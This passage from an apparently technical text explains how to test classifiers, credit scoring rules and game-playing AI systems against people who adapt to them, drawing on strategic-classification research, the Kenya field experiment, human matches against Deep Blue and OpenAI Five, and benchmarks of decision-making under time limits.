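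A robust classifier can also do worse than an ordinary one when nobody attacks it. In Bunzel's figures, the most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the best ordinary model. If attacks always fool the ordinary model, the robust one makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 7% of images come from attackers. That threshold would be far lower where one successful attack does more harm than many ordinary mistakes. The share of attacks can also rise, because anyone who finds a reliable way past the ordinary model has a reason to keep using it.

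## Testing scoring rules against people who change their behaviour

People who apply for a loan, a benefit or a college place also adapt to the rule used to assess them, but unlike spammers and malware authors, many of them deserve approval. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of an admissions model that counts the books in a child's home. The number of books predicts success at school, so parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite research from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula for deciding who qualified for a benefit programme. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

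Hardt and colleagues point out that a zero-sum game is a poor model of such decisions, because a good student and a good college both gain when the college admits her. A decision-maker that stops gaming by refusing more people may turn away applicants it should accept, so a test has to count these wrongly refused applicants.

### Publishing a rule and predicting the response

In Hardt and colleagues' model, which they call strategic classification, the decision-maker moves first and publishes a rule f. For an application x, f(x) is 1 if the rule accepts it and −1 if it doesn't. Changing x into another application y costs the applicant c(x, y), and the applicant submits

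Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 units, so rejected applicants look for the cheapest application that would pass and submit it if the change costs less than 2. Everyone else leaves the application alone. The decision-maker wants to reach the decision that the original application deserved, h(x):

accuracy = share of applicants for whom f(Δ(x)) = h(x)

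The strategic maximum is the highest accuracy that any rule can reach once applicants respond to it. It can be well below 100% even if the decision-maker knows h exactly. For instance, if anyone could fake anything for free, the best rule would be to accept everyone or reject everyone.

Hardt and colleagues' main positive result is an efficient algorithm for separable costs, which have the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 100 books minus the price of 50. The algorithm learns from past cases and comes as close to the strategic maximum as the decision-maker likes. It works even when the correct decisions follow a pattern too complicated for ordinary learning algorithms, because applicants' changes smooth out the difficult parts. The result extends to applicants who can choose the lowest-cost of k separable ways to change, but the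 running time grows exponentially with k.

For general costs, even approximating the strategic maximum closely is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for every case. This remains true when costs behave like ordinary distances. Testing a given rule is much easier than designing the best one, as long as the possible applications are few enough to list, because the tester only needs to find the lowest-cost accepted application for each applicant. A tester can therefore often calculate how accurate a rule would be under assumed costs, but not how much better another rule could do.

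Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier when spammers did only a little gaming, and when the assumptions about what a spammer would lose by making each change were only roughly right. Those assumptions were still the researchers' own estimates.

### A credit threshold of 600

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, and only those with an honest credit score of 600 or more will repay. There are 300 applicants below 560, 100 spread evenly from 560 to 599, 100 spread evenly from 600 to 639, and 500 at 640 or above. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 600 and nobody games their score, it makes no mistakes.

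Now suppose applicants can game the score by moving debts between cards, at a cost of $10 a point. If a loan is worth $405 to each of them, they will pay for up to 40 points. All 100 applicants between 560 and 599 raise their scores to 600, and the lender wrongly approves them. A tester can't detect this from the submitted scores alone and has to compare the decisions with the original scores or wait to see who repays.

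Moving the threshold to 640 restores full accuracy, because applicants who began below 600 can reach 639 at most and those who began between 600 and 639 can all reach 640. But these sound applicants now have to game the score to get a loan they deserve. This costs them an average of $205 each, which the accuracy figure doesn't include.

The higher threshold works only if everyone can and does game the score. If only half of the applicants know how, the lender rejects 50 sound applicants between 600 and 639 who don't. Let p be the share who can game and t the number of points by which the lender raises the threshold, up to 40. The mistakes are then

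2.5 × [ p (40 − t) + (1 − p) t ]

The first term counts unsound applicants who get loans by gaming the scoring rule, and the second counts sound applicants who lose loans because they can't game it.

| Share who can game | Mistakes at 600 | Mistakes at 620 | Mistakes at 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 80% | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20% | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| None | 0 | 50 | 100 |

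When exactly half can game the score, every threshold from 600 to 640 produces 50 mistakes, and the lender's choice only changes how many are loans that default and how many are rejections of sound applicants. A default usually costs a lender more than a good loan earns, so the lender will probably prefer 640 and reject sound applicants who don't know how to game the score. A tester should report the two kinds of mistake separately and find out how many applicants can game the score before recommending a threshold.

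### The Kenya experiment

Hardly anyone had measured how real people respond to such rules until Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, ran a field experiment in Nairobi with 1,557 smartphone owners. They built an app like those of Kenya's digital lenders, which decide on loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. It recorded more than 1,000 measures of behaviour, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to traits the app tried to predict.

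In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment, which let the researchers observe their normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered each participant a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Some participants faced a penalty instead.

These weeks gave the researchers a cost for manipulating each behaviour. A person who earns β cents per action and adds Δ actions gains βΔ. The researchers assumed that the effort and expense come to ½cΔ², where c is the manipulation cost. The best choice is then

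Δ = β / c

so dividing the reward by the observed change gives c. Sending texts had a cost of 0.035, which means that a reward of one cent a text produces about 29 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls the cost was 0.48, or about two extra calls for a cent each. People also differed widely. Those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

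The researchers then built two linear rules for each trait that used at most three behaviours each. The standard rule used LASSO, a common form of regression that drops weak predictors, and assumed people would keep behaving normally. The strategy-robust rule used the measured costs to choose the weights that would predict best after people responded. For income, the standard rule subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent, enough to make a typical person send about 11 fewer texts. The strategy-robust rule subtracted only 0.107 cents, enough for about three fewer, and moved some weight to evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

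In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned the trait, the rule and whether participants could see the rule. Those who could see it saw the reward or penalty for each behaviour and had a calculator to try out different amounts. The table shows the typical difference in dollars (root mean squared error) between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them given their actual traits, averaged over the traits.

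| Condition | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour in control weeks | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Real rewards, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Real rewards, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When the rules were disclosed, the strategy-robust rule's error was 11% smaller than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the errors were 3.68 and 3.48, but that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Moving from a hidden standard rule to a disclosed strategy-robust one raised the error by 9.3%, slightly more than the 8% in the 2020 version of the paper. The strategy-robust rule did slightly worse on normal behaviour, so a tester who used only control-week data would have wrongly picked the standard rule.

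There are several reasons to be careful with these figures. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, so even without gaming, a rule's typical error was only about 1% smaller than if it had paid everyone the same amount. A lender with better predictors could lose more accuracy to gaming. In an updated online appendix to the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) acknowledge that they favoured traits for which the two rules differed substantially, which probably made gaming look more damaging than it would have with randomly chosen traits. They excluded one week because of a server failure and one trait because of a coding error. The strategy-robust rules they used also contained mistakes, but they estimate that the median rule still achieved 90% of the improvement that a corrected version would have brought.

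### Keeping the rule secret

Lenders often hide their scoring rules to prevent gaming. This worked in Kenya, where the hidden standard rule had a smaller error than either disclosed rule. Participants who couldn't see the rule mostly guessed wrong about what it rewarded, and 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the opposite direction. When the rule was disclosed, 75% went in the rewarded direction.

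But the participants had only a few weeks to work out the rules. The researchers also made sure that nobody who had seen a rule for a trait later faced a hidden rule for that trait. Real applicants can share information or learn from past decisions. Björkegren and colleagues quote a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

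Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study applicants who know past rules but not the current one, like students who have seen last year's admission cutoffs. Applicants in their model respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. Hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In other cases the factor is the number of different original applications that people could change into the same one.

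This second factor arises because hiding the rule also deprives the decision-maker of information. If applicants can see the rule, those who couldn't pass whatever they changed have no reason to change anything, so the decision-maker sees their true features. Applicants who have to guess the rule may change their features even when it doesn't help them. If 20 different applications could have been changed into the one that arrives, the decision-maker can't tell which was the original and learns less from its mistake.

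These results apply to decision-makers who don't randomise and who face the worst possible sequence of applicants. They also assume that some rule would make no mistakes, so they don't establish that a typical lender would do better by publishing its rule. But they show why a test of a hidden rule needs participants who have seen last year's rule and a sample of past decisions. The Kenyan participants had not seen these.

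Secrecy usually goes together with regular retraining, which can also mislead a tester. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining on the new behaviour reduced the error in use to 1,491, but the next round raised it to 4,215, and the rules kept alternating. Each rule had looked accurate on its training data. The strategy-robust rule had an error of about 7 both in training and in use. The researchers chose the numbers to make gaming very damaging, so the size of the gap means little. In a simulation based on the Kenyan data, retraining almost matched the strategy-robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

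### Relying on features that are costly to fake

A lender could instead drop any feature that applicants can easily change, but it first has to identify those features, and intuition is unreliable for this. In Kenya, the cost of manipulating the number of texts received was 0.037, almost the same as for texts sent, even though applicants seem to have little control over how many texts other people send them. At the other extreme, the cost of manipulating the average length of a call was more than three million.

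Dropping easily manipulated features also loses information. A phone's average battery level was among the best predictors of income or intelligence in the Kenyan data, but it was easy to manipulate. Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that giving such features less weight worked better than excluding them. An easily faked feature can deserve more weight if those who are good at faking it are mostly people the decision-maker wants to accept. If a lender found that applicants who understood its scoring rule also managed their money better, their gaming of the rule would help identify good borrowers.

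Frankel and Kartik explain in *Improving Information* that the most accurate policy gives manipulable data less weight than would be best once people have responded to the policy. When a lender reduces the weight on an easily faked feature, applicants have less to gain from gaming it and do so less, which makes the data more reliable. Refitting the rule to the new data would then raise the weight, and the gaming would return. A competitive loan market may have this problem permanently, since each lender takes applicants' behaviour as given and uses credit scores in whatever way is most accurate at that moment. A tester should therefore ask whether the lender can keep its weights where they are, and should repeat the test after each refit.

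### Rewarding real improvement

So far, every change an applicant makes has counted as gaming. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a review of the field, separates causal features from proxies. Changing a causal feature alters the quality the decision is meant to track. For example, a student who studies more becomes better prepared. A student who moves to a weaker school for a better class rank changes only a proxy, and looks stronger without becoming better prepared.

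In the credit example, suppose 60 of the 100 applicants between 560 and 599 raised their scores by paying off debts and will now repay, while the other 40 only moved debts between cards. With a threshold of 600, the lender makes 40 bad loans. A test based on original scores would count 100 mistakes, because it would treat the 60 who will repay as bad borrowers too. Raising the threshold to 640 prevents the 40 bad loans, but it also puts approval out of reach for all 100, so the 60 have less reason to pay off their debts. The lender gains only if the 40 defaults would have cost more than the 60 good loans would have earned.

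Improvement and gaming raise a score by the same amount, so a tester has to use later outcomes to tell them apart. A lender could encourage a random half of its applicants to pay off a card, give loans to both halves and compare their repayment rates. The Kenya experiment did not test this difference because its traits were fixed, and making more calls did not raise anyone's income.

### When people do not respond as the model assumes

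Nearly all of this theory assumes that applicants know the rule and choose the best response to it. Podimata's review notes that applicants seldom have full information about a rule, and that researchers haven't agreed on a standard model of how they respond without it.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the perfectly rational applicant with one based on prospect theory, an account of how people actually weigh risks. These applicants feel costs more strongly than equal gains, judge results against a personal reference point and overrate small chances. A rule designed for rational applicants can then guard against gaming that doesn't happen and reject sound applicants (over-defence), or let people through because they change their features more than a rational applicant would (under-defence).

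Both can happen at the 640 threshold. Suppose everyone can game the score, but each dollar spent doing so feels like two. Applicants will then pay for only 20 points instead of 40. The 50 sound applicants between 600 and 619 give up and the lender rejects them, although a threshold of 620 would have sorted everyone correctly. If applicants instead overestimate what they stand to gain and pay for 60 points, the lender approves the 50 unsound applicants between 580 and 599.

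Lv and colleagues account for these biases when training the classifier and report good results on synthetic and real datasets. Their general theorem provides little further support, because it assumes that a rule misjudges some applicants near the threshold and concludes that its error is above zero. The new model also needs more information than the old one, because a lender has to know how strongly its applicants feel costs and what they compare themselves with. A wrong guess could produce the same two failures.

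The Kenyan results support part of the objection. The researchers' model predicted an error of 7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, but the actual error was 4.64, so gaming did much less damage than predicted. For the strategy-robust rule, the prediction of 4.02 was close to the actual 4.13. The model was good enough to choose between the rules but not to predict how badly the standard one would fail. Participants also responded less to penalties than to rewards, the opposite of what a simple version of loss aversion would suggest. However, few people faced penalties, and the number of texts they sent could not fall below zero.

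Allowing for differences between people mattered most. When Björkegren and colleagues removed the unexplained differences in gaming ability from their model, it predicted the disclosed rules' errors no better than assuming that nobody would change their behaviour. With too much variation, it predicted them worse than that assumption did. The credit example is just as sensitive to the share of applicants who can game.

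A lender that can't run a 27-week experiment could start with a survey. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. But the researchers calculated that using the survey-based costs would reduce the disclosed income rule's error from 3.88 to 3.64, compared with 3.59 using the measured costs. The survey did not improve the rule for intelligence.

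## Testing against human players in board and video games

The participants in Kenya who saw the disclosed rule knew what they were trying to beat, but a champion who plays a machine in public usually has only a few games to work out how it plays. Such a match can show that the machine is strong, but testing how exploitable it is requires different conditions.

### What a record of wins and losses shows

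The Generals.io agent described earlier played the two highest-rated humans on the game's public ladder, a site that pairs players for ranked games. It beat one of them 189–67 and the other 32–18. If w is the share of games won and n the number of games, a rough 95% interval for the true win rate is

w ± 1.96 × √( w (1 − w) ÷ n )

The first record gives a win rate of 74%, with an interval from 68 to 79%, and the second gives 64%, with an interval from 51 to 77%. The formula makes intervals slightly too narrow for short series. An exact calculation for the second record, 32–18, gives 49 to 77%, which narrowly includes the 50% expected if the two players were equal. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports a lower limit of 51%, but that limit is one-sided and allows a 5% chance of error at the lower end instead of 2.5%.

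The 32–18 record also includes eight games played after the two-month test period. During that period the score was 25–17, and a player of equal strength would do at least that well about 14% of the time. The researchers extended both records to the same date, but fixing the number of games or the closing date in advance is safer. If someone can stop a series when the score looks good, the result will tend to overstate the machine's strength.

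A machine that loses a share q of its games has probability (1 − q)ⁿ of playing n games without a loss. For q = 14% and n = 20, this is about 5%, so a 20–0 record is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 299 games without a loss.

All these figures assume that the odds stay the same from game to game, which is wrong once a player finds an exploit. Suppose a machine beats someone 200 times in a row, which puts the upper limit on its loss rate at 1.5%. The player then discovers a trick that always works and wins every game from the 201st on. The 1.5% limit applies only to the way he played before the discovery, and more games of that kind would have tightened it without accounting for the trick. Kellin Pelrine's wins against a top Go bot, for example, came after he had learned the cyclic attack.

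A tester should look at each player's results in order, as well as the total. But when many people play, a few will do well by luck. If 1,000 people each play ten games against a machine that loses 5% of the time, about 12 will win three or more. The tester can ask those 12 to play again, and anyone with a real exploit should keep winning.

### Setting the terms

Human players who are meant to find a system's weaknesses need time to study it before the official games. A copy to practise against is most useful, followed by recordings of its past games. The system should then stay unchanged until testing ends. If its builders repair it between games, as Libratus's builders did, an exploit may disappear before anyone can confirm it.

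A prize for winning the match encourages sound, careful play, but looking for a flaw means trying strange moves and losing many games. Paying players by their results relative to each other, as in the Libratus match, also discourages them from sharing discoveries. It might be better to give the prize to the first person who describes a tactic in advance and then wins eight of ten new games with it. Against a machine that normally loses 5% of its games, the chance of doing that by luck is less than one in 500 million.

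In video games, a machine may also win through faster reactions or better information. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team game Dota 2, reacts in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 milliseconds for a typical human reacting to something seen. The program also receives all the information available to its team at every step, whereas a person has to click around the map to see it. Berner and colleagues doubt that these differences matter much, but they did not run matches without them.

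One way to test whether a program relies on fast reactions is to delay its actions. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) used such delays in a simple fighting game. With no delay, the programs didn't predict the opponent's moves and simply reacted to them. With a very long delay, play became almost random. The standard delay was 8 frames at 60 frames a second, or 133 milliseconds, and matching a typical human would take about 15 frames. A tester could run a match at the program's normal speed and again with a human-like delay. If people win only in the delayed version, the program's fast reactions had been making up for poor decisions.

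### Chess programs and Deep Blue

Chess players were looking for weaknesses in machines long before anyone trained a neural network to do it. The programs of the 1980s and 1990s examined huge numbers of continuations, but only to a limited depth, and then judged the resulting positions by fairly crude rules. Players who understood this avoided open positions with many captures and checks. They locked the pawns together and prepared attacks too slowly for the program's search to reach the danger. They also played unusual opening moves to take the program out of its library of stored openings.

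This style of play, known as anti-computer chess, could work against programs that were much stronger in ordinary positions. In a fast online game in 2008, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura closed the position against Rybka, then the leading program, and won after 271 moves.

The world champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million positions a second, won the rematch 3½–2½. Kasparov tried anti-computer chess in the rematch, most obviously in the drawn third game, which he opened by moving his queen's pawn one square instead of the usual two.

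Deep Blue's historic match against Kasparov was weak evidence of its strength and even weaker evidence of its robustness. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. If the players had been equal, each would have had a 50% chance of winning at least two of the three decisive games. Kasparov had no games by the new version to study, and IBM's team could adjust the program between games. The winner received $700,000 and the loser $400,000, which gave Kasparov good reason to play for the result rather than experiment. IBM then retired the machine without another match, so nobody could spend a few months looking for its weaknesses.

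### OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base, and each player controls one character. OpenAI started with a one-on-one version of the game. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the latest version of its bot won 26 of 27 games against six current or former professionals over five days in August 2017.

OpenAI kept changing its bot between matches. Apart from games against an older version, its only loss came on the first day, when a professional called Pajkatt bought a healing item unusually early and baited the bot into fights it expected to win. OpenAI added the purchase to the bot's training. On 9 August the bot beat Arteezy, a top player, 10–0. The next day Sumail, another leading player, lost 6–0 to a newer version and called it unbeatable. He also played the 9 August version and beat it two games to one, so its ten straight wins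 against Arteezy were a poor guide to how it would do against another expert.

OpenAI let people at a Dota tournament try to beat its bot by any means. They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit. Both sides receive computer-controlled soldiers, and some players lured dozens of them into a chase around the map until the bot's defensive tower fell. Others bought two cheap items that made them faster than the bot at the start, got an early kill and used the lead to get another. Only skilled players could manage the third exploit, which was to land several difficult attacks in the opening moments.

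Only the last of these looks like ordinary good play. Chasing soldiers around the map would be an odd tactic against a strong human, which may be why the professionals hadn't tried it.

### OpenAI Five and the public

OpenAI's five-player system, OpenAI Five, did worse when someone else chose its heroes. OpenAI reported that the human team won the third game of a 2018 demonstration after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for the system. OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* describes close losses to professionals later that year, in games where a third party supplied the line-ups.

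On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. That result is compatible with a true loss rate as high as 78%. OG's captain, N0tail, said in an interview quoted by Irpan (2019) that his team would certainly win at least one game out of five and would start winning more if they played ten. Irpan predicted that once the public could play, the number of people trying would matter more than their skill.

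OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five for four days to find out whether it could be exploited, as OpenAI's earlier one-on-one bot could. The table compares how the two systems performed against experts and the public.

| System and opponents | Games | Machine's losses |
|---|---|---|
| One-on-one bot, six professionals | 27 | 1 |
| One-on-one bot, tournament visitors | More than 1,000 | Total not given; three kinds of exploit |
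| OpenAI Five, world champions | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI Five, 3,193 public teams | 7,257 | 42 |

OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the public games, but Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins. Some teams quit before play started because they didn't like their heroes. Leaving out all the abandoned games raises the loss rate only from 0.6% to 1.0%.

OpenAI Five's losses were unevenly spread. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once, but Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that a single team took 10 of the 42 human wins. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* says that those ten came in a row and that the team used the same strategy throughout. The strategy was split-pushing, in which players spread out to attack several parts of the map instead of fighting as a group. If humans had the same 0.6% chance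 of winning every game, ten wins in a row would be essentially impossible, so the team was either far better than the others or had found a weakness. A weakness is plausible, since Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles.

An overall win rate of 99.4% therefore describes the risk poorly, because most teams had almost no chance of winning while one team was apparently almost certain to win. Four days was also too short to see how far the strategy would spread once other teams heard about it.

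The public games also did not show how good an opponent could be. OpenAI trained a second version of the system from scratch, using about 20% of the original's computing, and it beat the original in more than 98% of games. The second version was probably just a better player, and it benefited from everything the team had learned about the game and the training code. Still, people had lost to the original more than 99% of the time, and those results gave no sign that such a dominant opponent could be trained with so little computing.

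OpenAI Five's results also apply to a restricted version of the game. The system could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the rules excluded items that let one player control several units at once.

### Two months on a public ladder

The Generals.io test, which ran from April to June 2026, avoided some of these problems. In the game, two armies fight on a grid, most of which is hidden from each player, and whoever captures the other side's general wins. The researchers put one version of their agent on the ladder and left it unchanged throughout. The site publishes recordings of every game, so opponents could study how the agent played and play it again the next day.

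The agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. That figure depends on the mix of opponents, because the agent won 88% of its games against people rated below 80 but only 70% against those rated 100 or more.

The results for individual opponents are better evidence about exploits. Of the 24 opponents who played at least ten games during the two months, none won more than half. The best record was 9 wins in 21 games, which is unremarkable for a strong player, since people rated 100 or more won 30% of their games. Anyone with a reliable trick, like the team that split-pushed against OpenAI Five, should have stood out. The two top players also had time to learn. One of them played 249 games in the period, and the agent won 12 of the 15 games that the two played afterwards. These records show no sign that either had found a way to beat it.

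This is better evidence than a short exhibition match, but it has limits. The games were ordinary ladder games, with no prize for finding a flaw. Players who care about their rating have a reason not to spend 50 games trying strange strategies. The researchers also didn't train an opponent against the agent, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

Speed may have helped the agent as well. Each turn lasts half a second, and the agent typically needed 32 milliseconds to choose a move. A person has to take in the board, decide and enter the move in the same half second. Both sides were limited to one move a turn, so the agent couldn't act more often, but the results don't show whether its judgement was better or just quicker.

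### Fighting games and Pokémon

Other studies have tested the same kind of program against both trained opponents and people. In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained programs to play Street Fighter II with several methods, including the league training behind the StarCraft II program AlphaStar. They then froze the best program from each method and trained an exploiter against it. The exploiters won 88 to 100% of their games.

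The programs defended sensibly when attacked, but human testers could also beat them "rather consistently" by staying in a defensive posture and throwing low kicks at the right moment. This is an informal observation, because Li and colleagues don't report the number of games or how skilled the testers were. The game's built-in opponent also outranked most of the programs.

Skill had little to do with exploitability. When playing on the left side of the screen, the best league-trained program was rated 600 points above the best program trained by a simpler method, so it should win about 97% of their games. Yet exploiters beat the stronger program 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the weaker one.

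McDonald and colleagues found something similar in their simpler fighting game. A program trained with a method called EMAgnet beat two rival programs head to head, but trained opponents exploited it more consistently than they exploited the rivals. The difference between it and the two rivals was not statistically significant. They have not yet tested the programs against people. As training went on, their programs became less likely to attack an opponent who stood still, and more games against such opponents ended in a draw. A human player might quickly discover this, but a tester who used only active opponents could miss it.

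In competitive Pokémon, *VGC-Bench* (2025) reports that exploiters reached a win rate of nearly 100% against each of four agents after three million training steps. It also tested its best agent against three people. The agent won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and at least some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. Strong players learned to beat it after enough games in a row, so the opening games alone would have made it look much stronger.

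### Public access or expert opponents

Suppose an expert has a 5% chance of finding a machine's weakness in a short match, and a public team has a 0.1% chance. The chance that at least one of them finds it is then 23% with five experts and 96% with 3,193 public teams. As Irpan expected, a large number of public teams can easily be more likely to find a weakness than a few experts, provided that the teams try different things.

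Attacks that take skill call for expert testers. Ordinary players could not have landed the difficult opening attacks on OpenAI's one-on-one bot, however many of them had tried. Experts are also better at explaining what went wrong. Pajkatt's single win led directly to a repair, whereas many public results may show only that somebody won. Public wins are harder to trust, too. ONE Esports mentions allegations that human players cheated in the OpenAI Five games.

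Relying on either group alone is risky, since it took a trained adversary to find the cyclic attack that Pelrine then learned to use in Go. A sensible division of work would be for trained adversaries to search for weaknesses, experts to work out which ones a person could use, and members of the public to find crude tricks that the other two missed.

Public access is risky outside games, because anyone who finds a weakness in a bank's fraud filter can make money from it. The bank could give paid testers a copy that handles only simulated payments, and offer a reward large enough that reporting a flaw pays better than exploiting it.

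## Testing under time limits

The Generals.io results could not show whether the agent judged positions better than its human opponents or just moved sooner. Any time limit raises a similar question, because it can worsen a machine's performance in two ways. The machine may compute less than usual and give a worse answer, as when a chess program has one second for a move instead of a minute. Or it may compute as much as usual but give a good answer too late, as when a braking system correctly recognises a pedestrian after the car has passed the crossing.

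A machine with the first problem needs to use its time better, while one with the second needs to answer sooner, even if its answers get slightly worse.

### Algorithms that can stop at any moment

An anytime algorithm finds a usable answer early and keeps improving it until time runs out. Chess programs do this with a method called iterative deepening. The program searches one move ahead and stores the best move it finds. It then searches two moves ahead, then three, and updates the stored move after each complete search. When its time is up, it plays the stored move. Repeating the shallow searches adds little time. If each search takes six times as long as the one before, all the earlier searches together take only about a fifth as long as the last one.

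A tester should stop such a program at many different moments and plot the quality of its answers against the time allowed. For the simplest programs of this kind, the curve rises in steps, because an unfinished search does not change the stored answer. The curve applies only to the opponents in the test. KataGo, for example, normally plays better the longer it searches, but extra search did not make it safe from the cyclic attack.

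Language models that reason at length before answering usually give no useful answer if stopped early. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) cut off the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 after a fixed number of tokens (word fragments). In games that did not pause while the model reasoned, R1 scored 0.01 out of 1, compared with 0.39 for DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning. R1 made useful moves mainly when it finished reasoning within the limit, and otherwise it usually made no move.

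### Speed chess

Time limits also affect the opponent. Chess programs beat the best humans at speed chess before they beat them at slow chess. In May 1994, Fritz 3 beat Kasparov in a five-minute game at a tournament in Munich. The two tied for first place, and Kasparov won the play-off. That August, Chess Genius knocked him out of a London tournament in which each side had 25 minutes a game. He first lost a match to a computer at slow time limits in 1997, against Deep Blue.

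The short time limit weakened the programs too, but it hurt people more. With only a few seconds to think, a program may miss a long-term plan, but a person may also overlook a simple capture. A machine that beats experts at five minutes a side could therefore lose to them at two hours. A fast match is the wrong test for a machine whose opponents in real use will have plenty of time.

### When answers go stale

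Suppose one model is right 90% of the time but takes 12 seconds to answer, and another is right 75% of the time and takes 2 seconds. While a model is thinking, its answer has a 10% chance each second of going stale, meaning that the situation changes and the answer no longer works. If a is the model's accuracy, s the chance of going stale each second and t the time in seconds, then

chance of success = a × (1 − s)^t

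The slow model succeeds 25% of the time (0.90 × 0.9^12), and the fast one 61% (0.75 × 0.9^2). Which model does better depends on how fast the situation changes.

| Chance of going stale each second | Slow model succeeds | Fast model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 75% |
| 1% | 80% | 74% |
| 5% | 49% | 68% |
| 10% | 25% | 61% |
| 20% | 6% | 48% |

The two models do equally well when the chance is about 1.8% a second. Below that, the slow model is better. At 10% a second, another second of thinking is worthwhile only if it multiplies accuracy by more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A model that is right 75% of the time after two seconds would have to be right more than 83% of the time after three.

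If these are two settings of the same model, three runs separate the effect of computing less from the effect of answering too late. With the world paused, the model succeeds 90% of the time when it thinks for 12 seconds and 75% when it thinks for 2, so computing less lowers its success rate by 15 points. When the world keeps moving during the 2 seconds of thinking, the rate falls another 14 points, to 61%, because some answers come too late.

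The formula is too simple for many real tasks. It treats a late answer as worthless but harmless, whereas a late turn of a steering wheel may cause a crash. It also covers only one decision. In a long task, the fast model could answer six times while the slow one answered once, and might use later answers to correct earlier mistakes.

### Running the same tasks on different clocks

The basic procedure is to run the same tasks three times: with the world paused while the machine computes, at normal speed, and at a faster speed. Everything else should stay the same, including the starting positions, instructions and available actions. The paused run measures how well the machine decides without time pressure, and the normal-speed run measures how much of that performance remains when time is limited. The faster run shows how much margin the machine has if conditions get worse.

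*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure in RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks from six types of video game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. While a model decides, the game continues with the model's last accepted command. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a fixed target, such as 260 cleared lines in Tetris.

The test compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds to reply, with Jev, a model that scores a list of possible actions and took about half a second. The table shows each model's scores averaged over the six game types.

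| Clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Live | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice as fast | 1.5 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1-sol was better in five of the six game types with the game paused, but it scored almost nothing when the game kept moving. Its score hardly changed on the faster clocks because it was already so low. For a model this slow, a tester should also slow the game down to find the speed at which the model starts to fail.

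Speed alone did not ensure a good score. Another small model, Open-Jev-2B, answered in 0.4 seconds but scored only 1.65, about as badly as GPT-6.1-sol. The model with the best live score, 16.62, took 0.8 seconds. Average reply times can also hide long delays. In Mario, MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed had a median reply time of 0.88 seconds, but one reply in twenty took more than 13 seconds, long enough for Mario to run into several enemies.

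Pan and colleagues distinguish reply time from "action age", the time between the model observing the world and its action taking effect. Action age can be longer because an action may have to wait for the next step of the game. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model observed the board. But the reply took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667, so the snake had already moved down a square before it could turn. The turn then led it into a fatal piece of decoy food. A tester who checked the move only against the observed board would have marked it correct.

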